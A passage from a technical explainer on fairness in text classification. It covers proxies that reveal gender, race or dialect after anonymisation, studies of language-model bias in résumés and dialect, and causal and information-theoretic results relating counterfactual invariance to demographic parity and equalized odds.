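A classifier could label all these comments correctly, which satisfies equalized odds, and still mislabel every swapped version. The data contain no comments about food that mention Christians, so the errors would not affect the training loss or a comparison of the two groups. Another classifier could give each comment and its swapped version the same output, but label only the comments about food correctly. It would be word-invariant, with perfect accuracy for one group and zero for the other.

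This is an extreme case of the "patient education" example, in which the proxy occurs in all of one group's texts and none of the other's. The topic alone then identifies which group a comment mentions, so deleting the identity terms removes no information about the group. Contexts in real data overlap, so how much the topic reveals depends on the amount of overlap.

### Biographies without names and pronouns

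De-Arteaga and colleagues took the professional biographies and deleted each person's first name and eleven words: "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms". They then trained classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text.

Occupation itself is a proxy for gender, so the researchers tested whether the biographies also reveal gender in other ways. They kept the 21 occupations with at least 1,000 training biographies of each gender, and drew 1,000 women's and 1,000 men's biographies from each. In this sample of 42,000 biographies, knowing a person's occupation gives no clue to their gender. On test biographies balanced in the same way, a classifier that used only the set of words in each text predicted gender correctly 65.5% of the time, and a recurrent neural network, which reads the words in order, reached the 68.2% mentioned earlier.

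By the observer formula, 68.2% means that the network predicted "woman" 36.4 percentage points more often for women than for men. The invented proxy had a gap of 60 points, so the signal in the stripped biographies is weaker, at least as measured by this network.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also trained occupation classifiers on full and on stripped biographies. For each occupation, they computed the gender gap in true positive rates, then correlated these gaps with the share of women in the occupation. A positive correlation means that the classifiers tend to recognize women's occupations better, relative to men's, where women are more common. The table also gives the results of the swap test described earlier for the models trained on full texts.

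| Model | Predictions changed by the swap | Correlation, full texts | Correlation, stripped texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of words | 5.5% | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Average of word vectors | 12.2% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent network | 4.6% | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Deleting the gender markers made the gaps smaller and left overall accuracy roughly unchanged, so it was worth doing. But the gaps stayed very large for some occupations, and the correlation fell only modestly. Sensitivity to swaps was also a poor guide to this pattern. The model that averages word vectors changed more than twice as many predictions as either of the others, but its correlations were similar. (The correlation measures how closely the gaps follow the shares of women, not how large they are.)

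The pattern matters because it can make an existing imbalance worse. With the true positive rates given earlier, women's share of the surgeons falls from 14.6% in the test data to 11.6% among those the word-set classifier recognises from full texts:

(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 11.6%

A recruiter who relied on the classifier would start from a pool with a higher share of men than the profession has. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the classifier increases an occupation's gender imbalance in this way whenever the less common gender has the lower true positive rate. Deleting names and pronouns doesn't prevent this, because the correlation stays positive in the stripped texts.

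The researchers also looked for the words that had replaced the pronouns as clues to gender. Their recurrent network assigns each word an attention weight, which roughly indicates how much the word contributes to the prediction. The gender classifier gave the most weight to "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". In every occupation, an occupation classifier trained on stripped texts gave "women" more weight than one trained on full texts did, apparently because it relied more on the word as a substitute for the missing pronouns.

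### Longer lists and neutral wording

"Husband" and "mother" are also gendered words, and a longer list could include them. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, tried this with 8,992 letters for applicants to an American residency programme in anaesthesiology. They combined two published lists of gendered terms, including "father", "actress" and "sorority". They then replaced every male term with its female counterpart, so that all the letters read as if they were about women, and replaced the applicants' names with placeholders. This makes two letters that differ only in listed words identical, as under blindness.

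DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, identified the applicant's gender in 99.9% of letters that still contained the gendered words. After retraining on the altered letters, it was right 63.3% of the time. Always guessing "male" would have been right 69% of the time, although Alexander and colleagues describe the model's result as well above chance. The model recognised 40.3% of the women and 74% of the men, so its balanced accuracy, which is the better measure, was 57%. With about 900 test letters, that is roughly four standard errors above the 50% expected by chance.

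A signal therefore remained, but it was much weaker than in the biographies. This may be because the list was longer or because all the letters support applications to the same medical specialty.

Alexander and colleagues then looked for the words behind the remaining signal. "Humanitarian", "delightful" and "children" pointed to women, and "military", "combat" and "humble" to men. They masked the ten most predictive nouns, verbs and adjectives for each gender and retrained the models. DistilBERT's balanced accuracy fell only slightly, from 57.3% to 56% or 57%, depending on how they chose the words. Llama 2, a larger language model, now predicted "male" for almost every letter, which raised its accuracy to 69% but lowered its balanced accuracy to 50%. DistilBERT still detected some of the signal, although Llama 2's result alone would suggest that it was gone.

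More of the signal remained in an earlier study of letters, *Detect and Perturb* (He, Majumder and McAuley, 2021). The researchers used simple rules to replace gendered words with neutral ones in 29,170 reference letters for applicants to a graduate programme in computer science. The accuracy of a gender classifier fell from 92.5% to 74.0%. They had trained the classifier on unaltered letters, so one trained on the neutral versions might be more accurate. In one sentence, the rules changed "lovely girl" to "lovely person", but the classifier associates "lovely" with women. He and colleagues note that people can't list all such adjectives in advance, partly because their meaning depends on context. For example, "elegant" may carry a different bias when it describes a student than when it describes the student's theorem.

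For nationality, which had four classes, the rules lowered accuracy by just 0.2 points, from 74.9% to 74.7%. A word list can only help where the listed words carry much of the signal.

Even a neutral word can become a proxy if writers choose it more often for one group. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* shows how this happens in German résumés. The study paired 30 anonymous job-seeker profiles with 40 names and had several language models write a résumé for each combination, 1,200 per model. Each profile's content was the same for every name. The researchers then deleted the names and personal details and neutralised gendered job titles, merging "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau" (a male and a female specialist) into one term.

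A simple classifier, tested on unseen profiles, still identified the gender of the deleted name in 82.5% of ChatGPT's résumés, 87.7% of Gemini's and 67.0% of those by the smaller open model Qwen3-8B. It needed only five to eleven words on average. The most consistent was "Fachkraft", a neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for female names. For male names, ChatGPT tended to use the gendered term and Gemini tended to use "Profi". Using a list to swap "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau" leaves this signal intact because it lies in the choice between a neutral word and a gendered one.

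Whether a name was German or Turkish could hardly be predicted from the rest of the text, with accuracies between 50.0% and 52.1% for the same three models. The result for gender also depends on the tendencies of particular models, and thirty profiles are a small sample. According to the study, recoverable gender is not in itself evidence of discriminatory hiring, since a screening system may not use the signal.

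### Anonymised résumés and the decisions about them

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested whether language models can infer the attribute and whether their decisions change. They generated 100 résumés without names for real job advertisements in Singapore, and added a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. This section had forty versions, five for each combination of two genders and four ethnic groups. The male hobbies included "Building custom PCs" and the female ones "Baking pastries". Each résumé's qualifications were the same in all versions.

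The language models inferred both attributes almost perfectly. They reached F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1, of 0.911 to 0.980 for gender and 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity. By adding one kind of information at a time, the researchers found out where the signal came from. The scores for Gemini 3 Flash were:

| Information in the résumé | Gender | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
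| None of the four | 0.472 | 0.130 |
| Languages | 0.474 | about 0.97 |
| Languages and activities | 0.774 | about 0.97–0.99 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.861 | about 0.97–0.99 |
| All four | 0.980 | 0.972 |

The languages listed on a résumé were enough to predict ethnicity. Gender became predictable gradually as clues accumulated, as in the calculation with many weak phrases. Volunteers who saw the full résumés scored 0.96 and 1.00, about as well as the models.

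The added lines also changed the models' decisions. Tan and colleagues had 18 models choose between each version and the same résumé without the added lines. Averaged over the models, the best-treated group was chosen 6.5 percentage points more often than the worst-treated group. Versions that suggested a Chinese man usually ranked first, and versions that suggested an Indian applicant usually ranked last. When the models instead scored each résumé separately, male versions ranked above female versions in all four ethnic groups.

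Some of these details could be relevant to the job, since a robotics club may suggest technical skill. But the groups ranked in a similar order for mostly male, mostly female and mixed occupations. In a further test, the versions differed only in the languages listed, none of which the jobs required. The Chinese-associated version won most often with all four models tested.

The near-perfect scores show how strongly models can respond to stereotypical details. Because the researchers chose those details on purpose, the scores are weak evidence of how much ordinary résumés reveal.

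The direction of the effect can vary. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added one line to anonymised IT résumés saying that the applicant belonged to the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly white one (Georgetown or Emory). Although the prompts described the employer's culture and told the models not to discriminate, the models favoured applicants with ties to the historically Black colleges. Across this test and another that signalled race through names, the largest racial gap in interview rates was 7.6 percentage points.

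A college also indicates prestige and region, so race may not fully explain the preference. Karvonen and Marks offer indirect evidence that race matters. They used separate texts that signalled race openly to find a direction for race inside the models, then neutralised that direction. This greatly reduced the preference, even though nothing in their procedure referred to colleges.

### Writing style and dialect

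In all these studies, the attribute belongs to the person a text describes, or to the name a model was given for that person. Writers also reveal their own attributes, often without using any listed sensitive word. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They used Llama-3.3-70B to remove every message in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then had the same model guess each user's gender, country and age bracket from the remaining messages.

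| | Always guessing the largest group | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The numbers are F1 scores, weighted by group size. For gender and country, the first 5% of a user's messages was typically enough for a correct guess that did not change as more messages were added. The result for country is the least surprising, because Brazilians can be identified by their use of Portuguese.

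The model recognised 89% of the men but 50% of the women. In its explanations, it often cited questions about programming or finance as signs that a user was a man. A classifier that relied on the same cues would treat women with technical interests like men. Its predictions would still depend on gender, because the cues are more common among men in these data. Zaman and Garimella see harm in both cases, since users who fit the stereotype lose their privacy and the model misjudges those who don't.

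Dialect can be a proxy for race throughout a text. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) compared texts in African American English with texts in standard American English. These included 2,019 tweets and translations that change only the dialect, for example from "I be so happy" to "I am so happy". The tweets don't mention the writer's race, and swapping identity terms would usually leave them unchanged.

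The researchers gave the texts to twelve models, including GPT-2, GPT-4 and RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, and asked about the writers. The models associated African American English with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid" and with less prestigious occupations. In an imaginary trial in which the text was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the defendants were already guilty of murder, they sentenced 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second to death. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

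Hofmann and colleagues also asked some of the models about African Americans directly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both trained with human feedback, gave only positive adjectives for the group but associated the dialect only with negative ones. A test that varied only the group's name would have missed the negative associations.

Strictly speaking, these numbers measure dependence on dialect. How much dependence on race follows from them depends on who uses the dialect. If a share p of Black defendants and a share q of white defendants wrote in African American English, and the groups' texts differed in no other way, the gap in conviction rates would be

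(68.7 − 62.1) × (p − q) = 6.6 × (p − q) percentage points

If half of the Black defendants and none of the white ones use the dialect, the gap between the groups is 3.3 points. Other differences between the groups' texts could widen or narrow it.

Later studies find dialect bias in other settings. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models on judgments relevant to housing. All ten associated both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English, and Nigerian Pidgin fared worst overall. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when models rated the writers of equivalent tweets in two dialects together than when they rated them separately.

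## Causal assumptions under which invariance implies independence

A much harder test than a word swap would also change everything else in the text that the person's gender influenced. A model that passes this test satisfies demographic parity or equalized odds if the text, the label and the attribute are causally related in one of a few specific ways.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the harder test with potential outcomes, a notation for what would have happened in other circumstances. X(a) is the text that would have existed if the attribute had been a, with everything that the attribute does not affect left as it was. For a woman's biography, X(woman) is the biography itself, and X(man) is a text that nobody ever wrote. Let h be the whole classifier, from text to prediction, so that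 h(x) = g(f(x)). It is counterfactually invariant if

h(X(a)) = h(X(a′)) for all values a and a′,

except in cases of probability zero.

The formula resembles the one for word invariance, h(s(x)) = h(x), but s(x) only swaps listed words, while X(a) also changes the hobbies, the college, the choice of adjectives and anything else the attribute causes. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, illustrates how much work it takes to produce such a text. It starts from an explicit causal model of a person's characteristics. Changing one characteristic also changes those that depend on it, and GPT-4o then writes a new text from the full list, using the same persona and template as before.

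A word swap produces the counterfactual text X(a) only if the attribute influences nothing except the listed words. Veitch and colleagues constructed such a case. They took Amazon reviews, tossed a coin for each one, and changed "the" to "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy" depending on the result. Since the coin affected nothing else, exchanging the endings gave the exact counterfactual. They also say that training on swapped identity terms, as Garg and colleagues did, enforces counterfactual invariance directly. This overstates what the swaps achieve if the group a comment mentions also affects its topic or tone.

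Let A be the sensitive attribute and U the part of the text that A does not influence. Veitch and colleagues prove that, when A is discrete, a classifier is counterfactually invariant if and only if its prediction depends on U alone. Counterfactual invariance therefore guarantees that the prediction is independent of A if and only if U is independent of A.

### Three causal structures

In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, and two variables can be associated only if an open path connects them. A path is closed where two arrows meet head to head, as in U → Y ← A, because two separate causes of the same effect need not be related. Holding Y fixed, by looking only at cases with the same Y, opens that path. For example, if a comment is toxic but its topic is harmless, its toxicity probably comes from its tone, so topic and tone become associated among toxic comments.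 Where the arrows on a path don't meet head to head, holding the variable fixed closes the path.

The attribute and the label may also be associated without either causing the other, either because they share a cause (confounding) or because the chance that a case enters the data depends on both (selection). Theorem 3.2 of Veitch and colleagues covers three combinations.

**The label causes the text.** A film reviewer decides on a star rating and then writes a review to explain it. The attribute is the film's genre, and the rating should not change merely because Hugh Grant replaces Adam Sandler. Genre and rating may still be associated, for instance because fans of romantic comedies rate all films more generously than fans of horror. The only open path between U and A is then

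U ← Y – A

where the dash stands for confounding or selection. Holding Y fixed closes it, so U ⟂ A | Y, and a counterfactually invariant classifier satisfies equalized odds. It will usually violate demographic parity, because the ratings themselves differ between genres.

The graph has no arrow from the attribute to the label, so biographies fit it only if gender doesn't influence which occupations people enter. They do seem to fit the rest of the structure, since people have an occupation before anyone writes about it. If gender does influence occupation, X(a) may change the occupation as well, and a mention of surgery no longer belongs to U. A counterfactually invariant classifier then couldn't use the best evidence of what the person does. Defining the counterfactual so that the occupation stays the same would avoid this. Invariance would still imply equalized odds if gender is connected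 to the remaining evidence only through occupation.

**The text causes the label, with confounding but no selection.** Suppose the label Y is whether readers mark a product review as helpful, and the attribute A is whether the review is positive or negative. Veitch and colleagues suppose that books get more positive reviews than other products, and that people who buy books click "helpful" more often. On every path between U and A, two arrows meet at Y, so the path is closed unless Y is held fixed. U is therefore independent of A, and a counterfactually invariant classifier satisfies demographic parity. Equalized odds may fail, because comparing reviews with the same label opens the paths.

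The example also shows how demanding the assumption is. The type of product probably affects U too, since reviews of books mention plots and chapters whether or not the reviewer liked them. If books get more positive reviews, the word "chapter" is associated with positive sentiment even though sentiment does not cause its use, and a counterfactually invariant classifier that uses the word can violate demographic parity. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs require U to be independent of A apart from any association through Y, and that a common cause of U and A would violate this requirement. The same problem arises with toxicity labels. Annotators read a comment before they label it, so the text causes the label, but the forum a comment comes from may affect which groups it mentions, what else it discusses and how strict its annotators are.

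**The text causes the label, with selection but no confounding.** Here the theorem needs a further assumption, that the association between attribute and label is "purely spurious":

Y ⟂ X | U, A

Counterfactual invariance implies equalized odds if, once U and the attribute are known, the rest of the text contains no more information about the label.

Suppose 1,000 comments mention a certain group and 1,000 do not. In each set, 500 contain an insult. Annotators label 400 of these as toxic, along with 100 of the 500 comments without an insult. A classifier that flags insults treats the two sets alike. Now suppose the archive discards a random half of the harmless comments that do not mention the group. The remaining data look like this:

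| | Mention the group | Do not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Comments flagged | 500 / 1,000 = 50% | 450 / 750 = 60% |
| Toxic comments flagged | 400 / 500 = 80% | 400 / 500 = 80% |
| Harmless comments flagged | 100 / 500 = 20% | 50 / 250 = 20% |

The selection broke demographic parity but preserved equalized odds. It opened the path U → Y → selection ← A, and holding Y fixed closes it. But holding Y fixed would also open any path on which two arrows point into Y, so the theorem has to exclude confounding and any influence of the attribute on the label through the text.

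When the text causes the label and both confounding and selection are present, the theorem guarantees neither condition.

### Independence without invariance

The theorem establishes only that counterfactual invariance implies independence, not the converse. Independence requires predictions to have the same distribution in each group, while counterfactual invariance requires the same prediction for two versions of a text, at most one of which exists.

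Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show how little the first says about the second. Consider a yes-or-no prediction that is positive for half of the women and half of the men. There are four kinds of people: those who would get a yes as either gender, those who would get a no as either gender, those who would get a yes only as a woman, and those who would get a yes only as a man. The shares

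λ, λ, ½ − λ, ½ − λ

fit the data for every λ between 0 and ½. With λ = ½, nobody's prediction depends on gender. With λ = 0, everybody's does, as in the classifier that combined pronouns with even and odd graduation years. Fawkes and Evans prove in general that no set of independence conditions puts any bound on the share of people whose prediction would stay the same.

They also prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only counterfactually invariant classifiers are those that use nothing the attribute influences. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences. For example, if the attribute raises a number by exactly two, a classifier that only checks whether the number is odd or even is invariant. This result limits the theorem's usefulness. If gender influences every feature of a text, a counterfactually invariant classifier will almost always have to give every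 text the same prediction, which makes it useless even though it satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds.

### Measurement error and selection

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) extends the theorem and shows that, under stronger assumptions, it also holds in the other direction. The paper considers three ways data can become biased.

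- **Measurement error.** The recorded label differs from the true one in a way that depends on the attribute. In their example, race does not affect whether people commit crimes, but it does affect whether the police report them. U and A meet head to head at the recorded label, so counterfactual invariance corresponds to demographic parity.
- **Selection on the label.** Patients with a disease are more likely to have laboratory tests, and so are wealthier patients. The data contain only people who had tests. The path from U to A runs through the label, so the corresponding condition is equalized odds.
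- **Selection on predictors.** A bank has data only on its own customers, and both their finances and their group affect who becomes a customer. The selection links U directly to A, and neither demographic parity nor equalized odds follows. But once U is known, the group adds nothing about the label, so the corresponding condition is calibration, in the sense of Y ⟂ A | Ŷ.

To illustrate this, Anthis and Veitch took census data on income, added an artificial protected class that influenced some of the other features, and introduced each bias in turn. They then measured how far a counterfactually fair classifier was from satisfying each condition:

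| Condition | Measurement error | Selection on the label | Selection on predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | −0.0005 | 0.1321 | 0.1428 |
| Equalized odds | 0.0906 | −0.0021 | 0.0789 |
| Calibration | −0.8158 | 0.2225 | 0.0040 |

In each column, the condition that the theory predicts has the value closest to zero. The researchers built the data to meet their assumptions, so the experiment confirms the reasoning but does not show that real data meet those assumptions.

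The three main assumptions are that nothing in the model is a common cause of the attribute and the other variables, that the association between label and attribute is purely spurious, and that the graph is faithful. Faithfulness means that variables are independent only when the graph implies it, not because two effects happen to cancel. Without faithfulness, independence does not imply invariance, as the example with graduation years shows.

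Faithfulness is a reasonable assumption about many natural processes, since effects would cancel exactly only by coincidence. It is much less reasonable for a classifier trained to satisfy demographic parity, because such training rewards any way of making the groups' predictions match, including by having effects cancel out.

The classifier in the experiment averages two predictions, one with the attribute set to each value. *CAFP* (2026) uses the same kind of averaging to correct existing models. It guarantees exact demographic parity only if the attribute is independent of all the other features, and proxies in text violate that assumption.

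### Two explanations for one proxy

The "patient education" classifier fits into this scheme in two ways, depending on why more women's biographies mention patient education.

Gender may influence the mention, for example because employers steer women towards teaching patients. The mention is then outside U, and the classifier is word-invariant but not counterfactually invariant. Its unequal prediction rates therefore do not contradict the theorem, which assumes counterfactual invariance.

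Or perhaps gender doesn't influence the mention, and the difference comes from how the biographies were collected. Women and men in the population might mention patient education equally often, while a website includes mostly women who mention it and mostly men who don't. The mention then belongs to U, and the classifier is counterfactually invariant. It still violates demographic parity and equalized odds, because this is selection on predictors, but it is calibrated by group, as Anthis and Veitch's result requires.

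Both explanations produce the same table of counts, so the biographies and labels alone are not enough to tell whether the classifier is counterfactually invariant, however many there are.

### Is counterfactual fairness the same as demographic parity?

Counterfactual invariance to a protected characteristic is also called counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva introduced in 2017. Under their definition, a prediction is fair if, given what is known about a person, it would have the same distribution had the person belonged to a different group. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that this causal condition is practically the same as demographic parity, a simpler statistical condition.

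They first prove that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. In the models they consider, each person's latent (unobserved) characteristics are independent of the protected attribute. A counterfactually fair prediction varies only with these characteristics, so it is also independent of the attribute.

This direction is sound if the latent characteristics are independent of the attribute. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, explain that this entails ignorability, X(a) ⟂ A, which normally holds only in randomised trials. For law school applicants, it would mean that if the men who applied had been born female, their grades and test scores would have had the same distribution as those of the women who did apply. But if born female, some of those men might never have gone to college or considered law, particularly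 in the 1950s.

Fawkes and colleagues also found a way to refute ignorability in some datasets. If ignorability holds for sex at birth in the general population, it can hold in the dataset only if no type of woman has a greater chance of being included than the overall inclusion rate for women divided by the rate for men. In the Adult income dataset, a standard benchmark, that ratio is 0.475. But the dataset includes every woman in the underlying census data who meets fixed criteria, such as earning more than 100 dollars a year, so some types of women are certain to be included. Ignorability therefore fails in this dataset, which means that the usual models cannot give the right counterfactuals for sex and that a truly counterfactually fair predictor need not satisfy demographic parity.

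The main dispute is over the other direction, from demographic parity to counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and define the latent characteristic as its output. A second predictor returns that characteristic. By stipulation, changing the attribute does not change the characteristic, so the second predictor is counterfactually fair.

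Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that a number computed from data does not become a cause because someone calls it a latent variable. Silva, one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness, gives a counterexample in which ignorability holds. Each person has two potential test scores, X₀ and X₁, one for each value of the attribute. Both are normally distributed, with means μ₀ and μ₁, standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, and correlation ρ. The predictor measures how far people are from the average of their own group:

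Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A

Ŷ has the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. Someone whose Ŷ is 2 would have had, in the other group, a Ŷ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 2ρ and variance 1 − ρ². If ρ = 1, it would have been 2 again, and the predictor is counterfactually fair. If ρ = 0, the person's actual score gives no information about the other one, which would have been 0 on average. Since nobody ever has both scores, neither observation nor experiment can determine ρ.

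Silva is right that demographic parity and counterfactual fairness are not equivalent. Rosenblatt and Witter's theorem shows that some causal model makes a given predictor counterfactually fair, and they acknowledge that they may choose the model. They also cite an earlier proof that demographic parity need not imply counterfactual fairness once the causal model is fixed. But the model is supposed to describe how the world works, and choosing it to suit the predictor removes the reason for asking about counterfactuals.

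Later papers give different accounts of how counterfactual fairness relates to demographic parity. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites Rosenblatt and Witter as having shown that the two are equivalent. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves only that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity when there is no confounding. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) avoids the problem of ρ by defining counterfactuals differently. It keeps one latent variable V fixed and redraws all other chance influences, such as whether a neighbour was noisy while a student did homework. Counterfactual fairness then becomes demographic parity among people with the same V, and ordinary demographic parity follows if V is also independent of the attribute.

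### The same person with another race or gender

All these results assume that X(a) is well defined. Anthis and Veitch show why defining it is difficult through the example of Bob, an imaginary Black defendant whom a court is assessing. A White version of Bob might have White parents, or White parents and grandparents. He might have grown up in the same majority-Black neighbourhood or in another one. Each choice changes the file the court would see and what counts as influenced by race. Anthis and Veitch don't settle which version to use.

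Some critics think there is no good answer to what it would mean to change a person's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart, in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), argue that anyone who imagines a person with a different race must first specify what race is and what would make the result a version of the same person. On a widely held view, race is a social category that consists partly of neighbourhood, schooling and treatment by others. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), explain why this seems to rule out causal models, which require that one can change a variable while leaving the others alone. If a researcher changes an applicant from Black to white but keeps a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution, the degree no longer has the same social meaning.

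Silva dismisses the objection. In his view, race having many aspects, with no single intervention that obviously controls them all, does not rule out some of those aspects being causes. Mossé and colleagues give a more detailed defence, treating race as a high-level description of many lower-level features, much as "red" is of crimson and scarlet. A change of race is then a change in some of those features, and the researcher has to state which ones count. This makes causal claims about race possible, but different choices of features can still lead to different verdicts on the same decision.

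Álvarez (2026) similarly concludes in *Implementing Causal Perception* that two people with different causal models can disagree about whether the same predictor is counterfactually fair. The problem also arises in practice. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) relies on language models' implicit knowledge to approximate counterfactuals, and acknowledges that how much it reduces bias depends on the causal model it assumes.

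Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, avoids imagining one person with two races. He asks how the same decision-maker would respond to two different people, one from each group. The researcher can give both people the same other traits v, or let each group keep its own typical mixture of traits. With y(1, v) and y(0, v) for the average responses to members of the two groups, the effects are

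all else equal: Σ [y(1, v) − y(0, v)] ρ(v)

within race: Σ y(1, v) q₁(v) − Σ y(0, v) q₀(v)

where ρ(v), which has nothing to do with Silva's correlation, is a common set of weights for the traits, and q₁ and q₀ are their distributions in the two groups. Leavitt regards both as causal effects and thinks the choice depends on what one takes race to be. It can matter a great deal. In data from an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning, Hispanic voters showed a preference for Hispanic candidates under the second definition and no detectable preference under the first.

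Leavitt writes about human decision-makers, but the formulas also apply to a classifier. If v is everything in a text except the listed words, the first formula gives the average effect of a word swap. If q₁ and q₀ are the actual frequencies in the data, the second formula gives the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions. For the "patient education" classifier, the results are 0 and 0.6. Neither calculation requires deciding what the same person would have been like with another gender, so someone who rejects such counterfactuals can still test for word invariance and demographic parity.

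## What independence of the representation guarantees

If an encoder's vectors are independent of gender, every classifier that takes them as its only input satisfies demographic parity, regardless of its task or training. This follows from probability theory, without causal assumptions. However, parity reduces accuracy when the distribution of true labels differs between groups, and a representation that is independent of gender in one population may not be in another.

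### From vectors to predictions

Suppose for simplicity that the encoder can output only a finite number of different vectors. Write g(ŷ | z) for the probability that the classifier predicts ŷ when it receives the vector z, which is 0 or 1 unless the classifier uses random numbers. A group's rate of prediction ŷ is then an average over the group's vectors:

P(Ŷ = ŷ | A = a) = Σ g(ŷ | z) p(z | a)

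The group appears only in p(z | a), because the classifier receives z and nothing else. If Z ⟂ A, then p(z | a) = p(z), so the sum is the same for every group, and demographic parity holds. Among people with the same true label, the rate is

P(Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y, A = a) = Σ g(ŷ | z) p(z | y, a)

and if Z ⟂ A | Y, this sum is also the same for every group, which is equalized odds. For continuous vectors, integrals replace the sums. Both results are cases of the data-processing inequality, by which processing a representation cannot add information about the attribute:

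I(Ŷ; A) ≤ I(Z; A)

The proof places no restriction on g, so it also covers classifiers built to discriminate. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) consider a data owner who sells representations to other companies. Some buyers don't care about fairness, and others may want to discriminate. If the vectors are independent of the attribute, the owner doesn't have to trust the buyers. Fair representation learning methods aim for this independence by training encoders to output vectors without information about the attribute. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) defines a representation as fair only if every classifier that uses it is fair.

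The guarantee no longer applies if the classifier also receives the person's name, or if an employer sets a different cut-off for each group. Even a second input that is independent of the attribute can invalidate the guarantee. In the example with graduation years, the coin toss B is independent of gender, and so is A xor B, but anyone who has both can work out A. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove that this can also happen for equalized odds: two sets of features can each make unfair classifiers impossible, while a classifier that uses both is as unfair as possible. So checking two encoders separately is not enough if a classifier will use both.

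### Approximate independence

Training rarely removes the attribute completely, so it matters how much unfairness a small remaining dependence allows. The total variation distance, introduced earlier for predictions, gives a limit. For representations it is the largest difference between two groups in the probability of any set S of vectors:

D = max over S of |P(Z ∈ S | A = 1) − P(Z ∈ S | A = 0)|

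A binary classifier outputs yes for some set of vectors. Its parity gap is the difference between the groups' probabilities of having a vector in that set, so it cannot exceed D. Madras and colleagues prove this bound and a version for equalized odds. The gap in true positive rates is at most D₁, the distance between the groups' vectors among the positive cases, and the gap in false positive rates is at most D₀, the same distance among the negative cases.

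The "patient education" encoder has D = 0.6, and the classifier built on it reaches that limit. By the observer formula, the best possible probe has balanced accuracy (1 + D) / 2. If that accuracy were 0.55, no classifier on the representation could have a parity gap above ten percentage points. But an actual probe may be less accurate than the best possible one, and an estimate of D based on it would then be too low.

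Some methods therefore calculate an upper limit without a probe. *FARE* (2022) restricts the encoder to a decision tree, which lets it certify a maximum gap for all classifiers trained on the output. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) instead uses the mutual information between Z and A. Its algorithm trains an encoder on one part of the data and tests it on the rest. If the test cannot establish with the required confidence that all gaps will stay below a chosen limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

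The mutual information has to be very small for such a guarantee to be useful. With two groups of equal size, a parity gap of δ requires at least

1 + ((1 + δ)/2) log₂((1 + δ)/2) + ((1 − δ)/2) log₂((1 − δ)/2)

bits of information about the group. For δ = 0.6 this is the 0.278 bits calculated earlier. A representation with only 0.01 bits still allows a gap of almost 12 percentage points.

### Equal predictions from unequal vectors

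Independence of the representation is sufficient for demographic parity but not necessary. Suppose a representation is a single number from 1 to 4, with this distribution:

| Value of Z | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Men | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |

A classifier that gives a positive prediction when Z is 3 or 4 accepts half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity although Z clearly depends on gender. A classifier that gives a positive prediction when Z is 2 or 3 accepts 80% of the women and 20% of the men. Parity for a single classifier requires only that the groups have equal shares on the accepting side of its threshold, as Parikh and colleagues point out, while independence of Z requires equal shares for every classifier.

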